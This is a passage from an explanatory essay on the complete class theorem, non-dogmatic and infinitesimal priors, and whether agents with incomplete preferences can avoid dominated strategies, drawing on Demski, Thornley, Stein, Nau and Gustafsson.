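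It is less obvious that the coin toss is better than A. The toss averages 5.5, but the agent scores either 1 or 10, and half the time it gets less than the 2 that A guarantees. The toss dominates A only if the agent values a gamble with known odds at its average score. If possible worlds also differed in how the coin lands, there would be four of them, the coin-tossing policy would score 1 in two, and A would be undominated again. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already treats known odds as an expected utility maximiser would. It shows that if such an agent is efficient, its choices also fit a set of weights on possible worlds whose odds are not given.

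### Demski's case for the theorem as a foundation

Demski prefers this argument for expected utility to Dutch books and money pumps. He thinks an argument for a decision theory should show directly why following the theory matters, and that the older arguments don't. They justify constraints on an agent's decisions by what would happen in imaginary games for money, which may have little to do with the decisions it faces. A Dutch book in effect defines belief as willingness to bet, and a money pump in effect defines preference as willingness to pay. But someone can believe it will rain without being willing to bet on it. Demski agrees with the many philosophers who think a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in someone's beliefs and doesn't show that they will lose anything.

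He grants that both arguments have practical uses. Asking people to consider a bet is a good way to find out how confident they are. A money pump can also make someone lose something other than money. For example, someone with cyclic preferences among ice cream flavours may never settle on one and so get no ice cream.

By the complete class theorem, if a policy isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior, another policy in the same decision problem dominates it. This result doesn't require a bookmaker. As Demski puts it, a Dutch book or a money pump reveals irrationality by exploiting the agent, while the theorem can be used to reveal irrationality by helping the agent. An adviser could show the agent the better policy, and the agent would have no reason to refuse it.

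This is an advantage, but the theorem constrains an agent only within the decision problem it is applied to. Suppose an agent makes two choices, and its total score in each world is the sum of the two results. It first takes (0, 1) over (2, 0), then takes (1, 0) over (0, 2). Neither choice is dominated, and each is Bayes-optimal for some prior. But the first requires a weight of at most one third on world 1, and the second a weight of at least two thirds. The agent's total is (1, 1), when the opposite choices would have given it (2, 2). The inconsistency appears only when both choices are treated as parts of one policy, so a single prior can account for everything an agent does only if its behaviour as a whole is efficient.

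The theorem also relies partly on hypothetical cases, because only one possible world is actual and a dominated policy may do no worse there. Suppose an agent's policy scores (5, 3) and an available alternative scores (5, 4). If world 1 is actual, the agent loses nothing by keeping its policy, but it still has a reason to switch because it doesn't know that it is in world 1. A money pump may depend on a series of offers that the agent knows nobody will make, whereas the theorem uses possible worlds that the agent can't rule out.

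## When must the prior give every possible world a positive probability?

The proof of the complete class theorem shows that an efficient policy's prior has no negative weights, but some weights could be zero. If a world has zero weight, what the policy does in that world doesn't affect its expected utility.

People often state a stronger theorem. Thornley, writing as EJT, says that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for a probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability (a non-dogmatic prior). Demski originally made the same claim in *Complete Class*. A policy that is Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior is indeed always undominated. But an undominated policy may not be Bayes-optimal for any non-dogmatic prior, unless the possible worlds, observations and actions are all finite in number.

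### Why a non-dogmatic prior guarantees efficiency

Suppose policy π is Bayes-optimal for a prior p that gives every possible world a positive weight, and suppose some other policy π′ dominates it. The prior-weighted average of π′ exceeds that of π by

Σ p(θ) [S(θ, π′) − S(θ, π)]

No term in this sum is negative, and at least one is positive, so π′ has a higher average than π, which means π was not Bayes-optimal after all. The argument works however many actions the agent has.

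A Bayes-optimal policy can be dominated if the prior gives some world zero probability. Suppose two policies score (5, 1) and (5, 0) in worlds 1 and 2, and the prior is (1, 0). Both average 5, so if no other policy does better in world 1, both are Bayes-optimal, although the first dominates the second. A policy that scored (5, −1000) would be Bayes-optimal too. If world 2 had any positive probability, (5, 1) would have a higher average than the other two.

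This also refutes the theorem as Demski now words it, which says that a policy is efficient if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Being Bayes-optimal for some prior, dogmatic or not, corresponds to a weaker property than efficiency, which statisticians call extended admissibility. A policy is extended admissible if no alternative is better in every possible world by at least some fixed margin. The policy that scores (5, 0) is extended admissible because (5, 1) is no better in world 1. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) proves that the two properties coincide if scores vary continuously over a compact set of possible worlds, a condition that holds for any finite set.

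If only one policy is Bayes-optimal under a dogmatic prior, that policy is not dominated. Any policy that dominated it would have at least as high an average under the prior, so it would be Bayes-optimal too, and the first policy would not be the only one. A dominated policy can therefore be Bayes-optimal only when it ties with another, and an agent can break ties with a second prior. Among the policies that do best under (1, 0), it could pick the one that does best under (½, ½), which is (5, 1).

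Suppose there are n possible worlds, and the achievable score vectors form a convex set that includes its boundary. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a policy is then efficient if and only if it survives some sequence of at most n rounds of this procedure. Each round keeps only the policies with the highest average under that round's weights, and the weights in the last round are all positive. The paper is about economies, with people in place of possible worlds and welfare weights in place of priors, but the mathematics is the same.

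### An efficient policy without a non-dogmatic prior

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, found the flaw in Demski's original version and explained it in a comment on his post. In her example, an agent forecasts the probability p that a coin will land heads. It scores −(1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and −p² if it lands tails. (Her comment swaps the two penalties, evidently by accident.) There are two possible worlds, one for each outcome.

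| Forecast of heads | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

A forecast of zero is efficient, because it scores 0 if the coin lands tails and every other forecast then scores less. Randomising doesn't help, since a random forecast does worse in both worlds than announcing its average.

Now suppose the prior gives heads a weight of q. The average score of a forecast p is

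−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

This is highest when p equals q, so the Bayes-optimal forecast is always the prior probability of heads. That forecast is zero only if the prior gives heads zero probability.

A graph with the score for heads on the horizontal axis and the score for tails on the vertical axis shows what goes wrong in the proof. The forecasts trace a curve from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) that bulges up and to the right. Forecasting zero probability of heads gives the left-hand end, where the curve is flat. The only line that separates the achievable points from the improvements on (−1, 0) is therefore horizontal. The prior is perpendicular to this line, so it is (0, 1), which gives heads no weight. Tilting the line to give heads a little weight would make it cut through the curve.

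Taylor asked whether the hyperplane could run parallel to an axis in this way. Demski conceded that it could, as he had assumed that every improvement lies strictly beyond the hyperplane, but the separation theorem allows some to lie on it. For example, (−0.5, 0) lies on the horizontal line and would be an improvement on (−1, 0) if the agent could achieve it.

Raising the forecast from zero to ε gains 2ε − ε² if the coin lands heads and loses ε² if it lands tails. The gain is 199 times the loss for a forecast of 1%, and 1,999 times the loss for a forecast of 0.1%. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so any positive weight q on heads justifies some small positive forecast. A positive forecast of ε beats zero whenever ε is less than 2q.

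### Finitely many actions

If the agent has to forecast in whole percentages, the best odds it can get are 199 to 1. A forecast of zero is then Bayes-optimal for any prior that assigns heads a probability of 0.5% or less, and most of those priors are non-dogmatic.

Demski guessed that his original version might survive with finitely many actions, but he didn't know how to prove it. He was right, and the mathematics dates from the 1950s. In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed that, with finitely many possible worlds, every efficient score vector is a limit of score vectors that are Bayes-optimal for non-dogmatic priors. In the coin game, the forecasts 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on are each Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior, and they approach zero. Che and colleagues point out how the finite case follows:

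1. **The achievable set is a polytope.** With finitely many observations and actions, there are only finitely many policies that don't randomise. The score vector of every other policy is a mixture of theirs. The achievable set is therefore a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a polygon.
2. **Each prior picks out a face.** The score vectors that are Bayes-optimal for a given prior make up a corner, an edge, a side or, if every policy ties, the whole polytope. A polytope has only finitely many such faces.
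3. **The non-dogmatic priors together pick out a closed set.** The score vectors that are Bayes-optimal for some non-dogmatic prior fill a finite number of faces. Each face includes its own boundary, so a sequence of points in these faces can't converge to a point outside them.
4. **Every efficient score vector is in that set.** By the 1953 theorem, each one is a limit of points in the set, and the set contains all its limits.

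Thornley's wording is therefore correct in the finite case, where a policy is efficient if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior. The same result appears in a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Meyer Girshick.

The theorem guarantees that some positive weight fits an efficient policy, but that weight may be too small to affect any other decision. In the earlier game of guessing a coin's bias from two tosses, always guessing one third allows the other world a weight of up to 20%. With ten tosses, the agent keeps that guess even after ten heads in a row, which are 1,024 times as likely in the other world, so the weight can be at most 1 in 1,025. The finite result also applies to a computer, because it can print only finitely many forecasts. But if its forecasts come in steps of one billionth, a forecast of zero requires a weight on heads of at most one in two billion.

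With infinitely many actions, the 1953 theorem doesn't give an equivalence, because a limit of efficient policies may be inefficient. This can happen only if there are at least three possible worlds. Che and colleagues adapt an example in which the corners of the achievable set are the point (0, 1, 1) and the points (sin t, cos t, 0), for a range of angles t from zero upwards. If the three worlds have weights in the proportions sin t, cos t and w, the weighted sum is sin² t + cos² t = 1 for (sin t, cos t, 0) and cos t + w for (0, 1, 1). The point (sin t, cos t, 0) is therefore Bayes-optimal if w is below 1 − cos t, and a positive w can satisfy this whenever t is above zero. As t shrinks to zero, these points approach (0, 1, 0), which (0, 1, 1) dominates.

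### Infinitely many possible worlds

If the possible worlds form a continuum, such as all the lengths a table might have, no prior can give each of them a positive probability, because the total would be infinite. The nearest equivalent is a prior that gives every region of possible worlds a positive probability. If average scores vary continuously from world to world, a policy that is Bayes-optimal for such a prior is still efficient. But with a continuum of worlds, an efficient policy may not be Bayes-optimal for any prior, even a dogmatic one.

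Suppose an agent takes a measurement x of an unknown quantity θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation one. The agent then guesses θ and loses the square of the guess's error. The standard policy is to guess x, which scores −1 on average in every possible world.

If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the Bayes-optimal guess is x × τ²/(τ² + 1). This is 0.9x when τ is 3 and about 0.99x when τ is 10. The standard policy of guessing x is the limit as τ grows, but it isn't Bayes-optimal for any single prior. Any prior implies a distribution of readings, and the best guess is x plus the slope at x of the logarithm of that distribution's density. The best guess is x everywhere only if this slope is zero everywhere, which would make all readings equally likely, and no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite line.

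The standard policy is nevertheless efficient. The usual proof uses a method that the statistician Colin Blyth introduced. Suppose a rival policy were never worse than the standard one and were better in some world. Since average scores vary continuously here, the rival would be better by at least some fixed amount throughout a small interval of worlds. Making τ ten times as large reduces the prior's weight on that interval about tenfold, so the rival's advantage under the prior falls at most about tenfold. But the best policy for the prior beats the standard one by only 1/(1 + τ²), which falls about a hundredfold. For a large enough τ, the rival would therefore beat the best policy for that prior, which is impossible.

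The argument breaks down if the agent measures three unrelated quantities at once, say a length, a temperature and a weight, and loses the sum of the three squared errors. Now a tenfold increase in τ reduces the prior's weight on a small region a thousandfold, while the most that any policy could gain still falls only a hundredfold. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that guessing the three readings is in fact inefficient. One policy that dominates it multiplies all three readings by

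1 − 1/(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

Its average score is higher than the standard policy's by the average value of 1/(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), which is positive in every possible world. If all three true values are zero, its average score is −2 instead of −3. If they are far from zero, the gain is small, at about 0.01 when their squares sum to 100. The policy improves the total score but may do worse on one of the three quantities.

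Guessing the readings is still a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, one for each τ. So being such a limit establishes efficiency for one quantity no more than it does for three, and the proof has to compare how fast the two sides shrink. Stein had turned this comparison into a general condition in 1955, which Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, set out as follows. For every possible world, and every ε above zero, there must be a prior with two properties:

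- It gives that world a positive weight.
- The policy's average under it falls short of the best possible by at most ε times that weight.

Any policy that meets this condition is efficient. Taylor's forecast of zero meets it because, under a prior that gives heads a weight of q, the forecast falls short by q², which is at most εq when q is at most ε. The converse, that every efficient policy meets the condition, needs technical assumptions about the decision problem.

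### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and colleagues avoid those assumptions by allowing a prior's weights to be hyperreal numbers. These obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic but include infinitesimals, some of which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A prior can then give every possible world a positive weight, even when the worlds form a continuum. If the agent may randomise, a policy is efficient if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for a prior of this kind, however many worlds or actions there are.

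The theorem compares the policy only with ordinary alternatives, and the coin game shows why this restriction is needed. Suppose the weight on heads, q, is a positive infinitesimal. A positive forecast ε beats zero only if ε is less than 2q. No ordinary positive number is that small, so zero is the best ordinary forecast. If the agent could also make infinitesimal forecasts, its best choice would be q, and the original counterexample would apply again.

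The proof rests on the finite case. Given any finite set of rival policies, if an efficient policy isn't equivalent to any of their mixtures, some finite set of possible worlds is enough to show that none of those mixtures dominates it. The finite result then gives a prior with a positive weight on each of those worlds. Hyperreal analysis extends this to sets that contain every ordinary world and every ordinary policy but behave mathematically as if they were finite.

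The same paper applies the method to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which is used when two instruments each measure the same quantity several times, with unknown levels of error. The estimator averages each instrument's readings, then combines the two averages, giving more weight to the instrument whose readings vary less. Duanmu and colleagues prove that it is efficient among estimators that combine the averages using only the observed variation. They use an infinitesimal prior and show, much as in Blyth's argument, that the estimator's shortfall is negligible compared with the prior's weight on any region of possible worlds.

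An agent that ranks all its options using infinitesimal weights is not an expected utility maximiser in the ordinary sense. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, also recover the equivalence with hyperreal weights, for finitely many worlds, and find that the resulting rankings satisfy the standard axioms only if the continuity axiom is weakened. Suppose an agent gives an infinitesimal weight to a coin landing heads. It prefers a point on tails to a point on heads, and a point on heads to nothing. But it would give up the point on heads for any ordinary chance, however small, of the point on tails, which violates continuity. The agent's choices still fit an ordinary prior that gives heads zero probability, but its preferences don't, because under that prior a point on heads is worth the same as nothing.

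## What does the complete class theorem assume about preferences, and what does its prior mean?

Thornley objects that the complete class theorem already assumes complete and transitive preferences by using numerical scores, since of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

His example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. No scores fit these attitudes. If the egg and the album had equal scores, the egg plus a dollar would score higher than the album, so the person would prefer the egg plus a dollar. If the scores were unequal, the person would have preferred one of the two from the start.

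A commenter asked why the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent. Thornley replied that without completeness there is no real-valued utility function, so policies have no score vectors. The proof then has no separating hyperplane from which to derive the prior. The commenter objected that a rock would then also be a counterexample, since it has no preferences. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all its options, which makes its preferences complete. The person with the gap can't be described that way, because they prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

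The assumption covers only outcomes within a single world. The theorem compares policies by dominance, which leaves many pairs unranked. For example, neither of two policies with score vectors (1, 10) and (10, 1) dominates the other, and this remains true if the first improves to (1, 11). An agent could have a preferential gap between these two policies, and the theorem would still apply to whichever one it picked. So the theorem neither assumes nor establishes that an agent has complete preferences between policies.

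### Demski's weaker assumptions

In *Complete Class*, Demski sketches a way to start from weaker assumptions. He first replaces the scores in each world with a ranking of lotteries, then applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem within each world to recover the scores. This explains where the scores come from, but the ranking has to satisfy all four of the theorem's axioms, including completeness.

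He then removes the independence axiom by making coin flips part of the world. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a plum. Given two coin tosses that both yield an orange on tails, however, it prefers the one that yields a plum on heads to the one that yields an apple on heads. This violates independence. If heads and tails are treated as separate possible worlds, the toss with the apple is better in the heads world and no different in the tails world, so it dominates the other toss.

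This works for fruit, but when the prizes are themselves gambles, the result depends on which sources of chance are part of the world. The person with the Allais preferences prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin decides whether they get to play, and a ten-sided die decides whether the 90% chance pays off. If only the coin is part of the world, the 50% chance of $1 million dominates, because they prefer the sure million after heads and get nothing either way after tails. If the die is also part of the world, neither gamble dominates, because the 45% chance pays more after heads and a roll of one to nine, but less after heads and a ten. Demski wants to start without any probabilities, so he needs the die in the world too, and dominance alone then doesn't rule out the Allais preferences.

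The theorem he uses for his last step does rule them out, but it has assumptions of its own. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers options that assign an outcome to each of infinitely many states, and assumes the following:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Of any two options that differ in only finitely many states, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
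- States in which two options have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them. Pivato calls this separability, and it corresponds to Savage's "sure-thing principle".
- Swapping the outcomes of two states makes no difference to the agent, which means it treats all states as equally likely.

An agent that satisfies these conditions has a value for each outcome. When two options differ in finitely many states, it prefers the one whose outcomes have the higher total value.

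To see how this excludes the Allais preferences, write M for the sure million and F for the gamble on the die. Before the coin toss, the person prefers F on heads and nothing on tails to M on heads and nothing on tails. By separability, they must keep this preference if something else replaces "nothing" in both options:

1. If F replaces it, they prefer F whatever the coin does to M on heads and F on tails.
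2. Swapping heads and tails makes no difference, so they are indifferent between M on heads and F on tails, and F on heads and M on tails.
3. If M replaces "nothing" instead, they prefer F on heads and M on tails to M whatever the coin does.

They must therefore prefer F to M, but they prefer M. The argument now relies on separability where it relied on independence before, and separability is an assumption about preferences that doesn't follow from dominance.

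Demski uses Pivato's theorem because it doesn't need continuity. Without continuity, some values may be infinitely larger than others. One of Pivato's examples is an agent that always picks the option with the better worst outcome, and breaks ties by how many states have that outcome, then by the next worst, and so on. Suppose this agent can have two apples for certain, or toss a coin for one apple or ten. It takes the two apples, because it values the second apple infinitely more than the next eight. This is the cautious choice that the complete class theorem was supposed to exclude once randomisation was available. To make utilities ordinary numbers again, Pivato adds the condition that any improvement, repeated in enough states, can match any other. Demski suggests that readers who dislike infinite utilities can assume they never occur, but this restores a form of continuity.

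After the last step, the argument still assumes transitivity, separability and completeness within each world, so Thornley's objection still applies. The agent must also treat some states as equally likely, which is innocuous for fair coins but is already a judgement of probability.

### Preferences without completeness

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness, keeps the other axioms, and works out what follows. His agent chooses among options that offer known odds of various prizes in each of finitely many worlds. Its preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and continuity, and include a best and a worst prize.

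A set of functions, rather than a single function, describes such an agent. Each function v assigns a number v(θ, c) to receiving prize c in world θ. The agent likes one option at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first option at least as high a total, with each number weighted by the probability of the prize. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members. If the agent's preferences are also complete, the set reduces to one function.

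With complete preferences, one more axiom lets us split that function into a probability for each world and a utility for each prize, so that v(θ, c) = p(θ) × u(c). Roughly, the axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries over prizes the same way in every world. Without completeness, the axiom guarantees only that at least one function in the set can be split this way.

Nau illustrates the difficulty with an example. We can think of it as an agent with two advisers, where the agent prefers one option to another only if both advisers do. There are two worlds and three prizes. Both advisers value the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1, but they disagree about the value of the middle prize and the probability of world 1.

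| | Probability of world 1 | Value of the middle prize |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The other adviser | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The average of their two functions | 0.2 | 0.325 in world 1, 0.231 in world 2 |

The average function belongs to the set, but it gives the same prize a different value in each world. Nau needs a stronger axiom to describe an agent's preferences using only functions that split into probabilities and utilities, together with averages of those functions.

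The geometry behind the complete class theorem still applies to this agent. Each policy now has two totals, one for each adviser, instead of a score for each world. If the agent never picks a policy when it prefers an available alternative, its choice is efficient with respect to these totals. The hyperplane argument then gives weights on the advisers for which the policy has the highest weighted total, and the weighted average of the two functions is in Nau's set. So a maximiser could have made the same choice of policy, although no single function describes the agent's preferences. Thornley is right that the theorem doesn't make anyone's preferences complete, but we may not be able to tell from a single choice of policy whether they are complete.

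### What the weights measure

Demski points out that his proof needs only a preference relation for each θ. It never uses the fact that each θ is a possible world, or that the agent is uncertain which one is actual. If each θ is instead a person, and the actions are collective decisions, the same hyperplane gives each person a weight, and an efficient decision maximises the weighted sum of their utilities.

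The economist John Harsanyi published a very similar result in 1955, which Demski considers the best justification for utilitarianism. As a commenter on Demski's post pointed out, the result doesn't establish that people should count equally. Demski replied that further considerations could favour equal weights, just as other considerations lead realistic agents to spread their priors widely. But a person's weight of one half is plainly not the probability of anything, even though it comes from the same mathematics as the prior in the complete class theorem.

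Whether a weight on a world measures belief depends on the units of the scores. Suppose an agent has a prior of (1/2, 1/2) and can choose between policies that score (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their averages are 2 and 1.5, so it chooses (3, 1). Now multiply every score in world 1 by 4, which makes the policies (12, 1) and (4, 2), and change the prior to (1/5, 4/5). The averages become 3.2 and 2.4. Both are 1.6 times what they were, and the same is true of any other policy:

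(1/5) × 4S₁ + (4/5) × S₂ = 1.6 × (½S₁ + ½S₂)

The agent's apparent confidence in world 1 has fallen from 50% to 20%, but its behaviour is exactly the same. Harsanyi's weights can be changed in the same way. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that one can absorb them into people's utility functions and take an unweighted sum.

Demski's first step makes this problem hard to avoid, because he applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem separately in each world, and the theorem doesn't fix the scale of a utility function. Assuming that an apple is worth the same in both worlds would fix the relative scale. This is often reasonable, but sometimes a good is worth more in one world than in another. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, imagines someone who has just eaten a sandwich and must choose between getting ice cream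 if it was normal and getting ice cream if it contained poison. They may choose the first even if they think poison very likely, because ice cream is worth more to them if they are going to live. An observer who assumed that ice cream was worth the same to them either way would wrongly infer that they think the sandwich was probably normal.

Nau argues more generally that even if an agent ranks prizes the same way in every world, we can't tell from its choices whether it also values them on the same scale, because a difference in scale affects those choices in exactly the same way as a difference in belief. But changing the scale can't turn a zero weight into a positive one, so whether a prior is dogmatic doesn't depend on the scale.

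Another reason to read the weights as beliefs is that they change with evidence as beliefs should. But people's weights do this too, as Andrew Critch found in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). He studied efficient policies for a group whose members differ in both their values and their beliefs. If member i starts with weight w(i), and thought observation x had probability P(x | i), then after x an efficient policy chooses the action a that maximises

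Σ w(i) × P(x | i) × u(i, a)

Suppose two people start with equal weights, meaning equal shares of influence, and one thinks rain is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 20% likely. If it rains, their weights become 80% and 20%, just as Bayes' rule would update the probabilities of two hypotheses. In effect, they bet their influence on their predictions, and each is happy to do so because each expects to win.

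Demski compares this with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on values and bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, someone who bets badly loses money but keeps an equal say over what the group should value. In Critch's framework, they lose that say as well. Each member has a single weight, so bad predictions about the weather reduce their influence over everything else. Demski calls this "perhaps, rather harsh".

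### Fitting a prior and using one

The first commenter on *Complete Class* objects that although any efficient outcome can be rationalised as the maximum of a weighted sum, a weighted sum need not have produced it. The commenter's example is Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between two people by maximising the product of what each receives. If they can receive any amounts x and y that satisfy x + y = 10, the rule picks (5, 5). That point maximises the equally weighted sum, but so does every other point on the line, so the weights don't explain the choice.

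If one person's opportunities become four times as large, the constraint becomes x/4 + y = 10. The rule then picks (20, 5), which fits only the weights (1/5, 4/5), whereas someone who used equal weights would pick (40, 0). If x and y are instead an agent's scores in two possible worlds, an agent that maximises their product chooses efficiently in both problems. But the prior that fits its choice depends on the available options, so the prior can hardly be what the agent believes. Demski says he basically agrees with the criticism.

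Carlsmith warns against the related mistake of thinking that someone who has beliefs and doesn't maximise expected utility by them must be choosing a dominated policy. In his example, a farmer values only apples. In a normal world, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. In a weird world, planting apples yields no apples and planting carrots yields five. A farmer who is 99% sure that the world is normal expects 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still efficient, because nothing else does as well in the weird world. It maximises expected utility under any prior that gives the weird world a probability of at least two thirds, but the theorem doesn't require the farmer to hold such a prior.

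Carlsmith also describes a world in which gods will reward you as much as possible if you stab a pencil into your eye the next time you sit down at your desk. If that world is on the list of possibilities, stabbing yourself is efficient. A rich enough list includes a world like this for every action, so efficiency rules out little or nothing.

### One decision or many

An agent can also choose efficiently in each of several decisions and still do badly overall. Suppose it accepts a bet that scores +1 in world 1 and −8 in world 2, then another that scores −8 in world 1 and +1 in world 2. Accepting the first bet maximises expected score only if the prior gives world 1 a probability of at least 8/9, and accepting the second only if the prior gives it at most 1/9. If scores add across decisions, the agent gets −7 in both worlds, whereas refusing both bets would have scored 0.

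The weights in a prior work here as exchange rates between worlds. An agent that accepts (+1, −8) gives up 8 points in world 2 for 1 in world 1, and an agent that accepts (−8, +1) gives up 8 points in world 1 for 1 in world 2. Carlsmith compares this to trading fruit. Someone who trades an apple for three oranges at one stall, then four oranges for an apple at another, has lost an orange. The same reasoning applies to tickets for fruit if it rains and tickets for fruit if it is sunny, so an agent that wants to avoid such losses should trade between worlds at consistent rates. Carlsmith adds that these rates can be split into probabilities and utilities in more than one way.

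How much this matters depends on which decisions the agent faces. Demski distrusts arguments from imaginary games and says his position has much in common with *Actualist Rationality*, a paper by the economist Charles Manski. He reports that Manski dismisses the complete class theorem as another bad argument, but Demski thinks it answers Manski's concerns almost precisely. Demski has a good case if the agent will be offered both bets, because it could refuse both and do better in every world. But an agent that will only ever be offered one of them loses nothing by accepting it, and any criticism of its choice would have to rely on the kind of hypothetical offer that Demski wanted to avoid.

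Even a record of both bets doesn't prove that an agent's policy is inefficient. Suppose the agent starts with a prior of (1/2, 1/2) and sees evidence that is nine times as likely in world 1. It now considers world 1 90% likely and accepts (+1, −8). It then sees evidence that is a hundred times as likely in world 2, so it considers world 2 about 92% likely and accepts (−8, +1). It has now lost 7 points whichever world it is in. Its policy may still be Bayes-optimal for its original prior, and therefore efficient, because the policy's score in each world is averaged over all the evidence the agent could have seen there.

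## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies?

An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness, so it isn't an expected utility maximiser. If it can still avoid dominated strategies in every situation, the first premise of the coherence argument is false. Thornley thinks it can. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent would do better by its own preferences if it made them complete.

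### The sweetening test

An agent that has to choose between two options will pick one whether it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap, so its choice doesn't show which is the case. To find out, you can improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it. An indifferent agent will prefer the improved option however small the improvement, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Thornley illustrates indifference with two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If you add an eleventh bill to either pot, the agent will prefer that pot.

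Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) give an example of a gap in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one of them. You have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. This makes saving your father slightly more attractive than it was, but you still don't prefer it to saving your mother. Gaps can also occur in trivial choices. Someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic may still have none after the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

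The test assumes transitivity. If saving your mother and saving your father were equally good, and saving your father with counselling were better than saving him without it, then saving him with counselling should be better than saving your mother. An agent that rejects this conclusion might have intransitive preferences rather than incomplete ones. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies exactly which rationality conditions such tests need to reveal incompleteness.

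Without a test of this kind, it would make no practical difference whether an agent's preferences were complete. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this by relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's indifference as gaps. The relabelled agent violates completeness but is no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap must remain after at least one slight worsening of an option. He also assumes that if it remains after a worsening of one option, it remains after some worsening of the other.

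### The money pump for completeness

Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has a gap between B and each of them. The money pump has two steps, or nodes:

1. At node 1, the agent has A. It can keep A and stop trading, or swap A for B and go on.
2. At node 2, the agent has B. It can keep B, or swap B for A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may swap at node 1. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may swap again at node 2. It then has A−, although it could have kept A. Looking ahead doesn't rule this out, because the agent has no preference at node 2 and can't predict what it will do there. It might end up with B, which it doesn't consider worse than A.

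Gustafsson credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who published it in 1997, and classes it as non-forcing. A money pump is forcing if a rational agent must go along at every step. Here a rational agent may go along at every step, but it may also stop at either node without acting against its preferences. The scheme is therefore a poor one for an exploiter, who could end up having only swapped B for A.

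Gustafsson still thinks something has gone wrong if the agent makes both swaps. He argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. Otherwise, the agent would never have violated a requirement that could have steered it away from the sequence. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample in which the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping A for B is an improvement under the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement under the second, but making both swaps leaves the agent worse off under either ranking. Gustafsson replies that, as stated, the example works only if the agent doesn't look ahead, and that the pair being worse under both rankings still gives the agent no guidance at either node.

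He also has a longer money pump that is meant to be forcing. It relies on a principle of precaution, which says roughly that you should avoid a later choice at which you might lose something and can't gain anything. Suppose you can take a banana now, or go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The principle tells you to take the banana. But you could go on and take the apple. If you valued the apple and the first banana equally, a tiny risk of ending up with the worse banana could break the tie, but it is odd for that risk to settle the matter when you can't compare them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

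### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Chang's money pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, so it keeps B when offered A−, which it likes less than A. Refusing A− doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

The policy also stops a repeating money pump that Bales and colleagues describe. The agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again, losing ten cents each cycle. Under Thornley's policy, it makes the first two trades but refuses the third, because A minus ten cents is worse than the A it turned down at the start. It ends up with B+, having paid ten cents for an upgrade it wanted. Bales and colleagues set aside the problem of repeated trades, but mention that agents might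 escape it by taking their past decisions into account.

Thornley proves that his policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can predict its later choices and take them into account.

In the simplest case, the agent turns down A at node 1 and has to choose between B and C at node 2. The proof is by contradiction:

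1. At node 1, the agent knew that going on would lead to B or C. If it had preferred A to both, it would have taken A. So there is at least one of them to which it doesn't prefer A.
2. Suppose the policy makes it act against a preference at node 2. Then the policy must forbid one option, say B, and the agent must prefer B to C.
3. The policy forbids B only if the agent prefers A to B.
4. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C.
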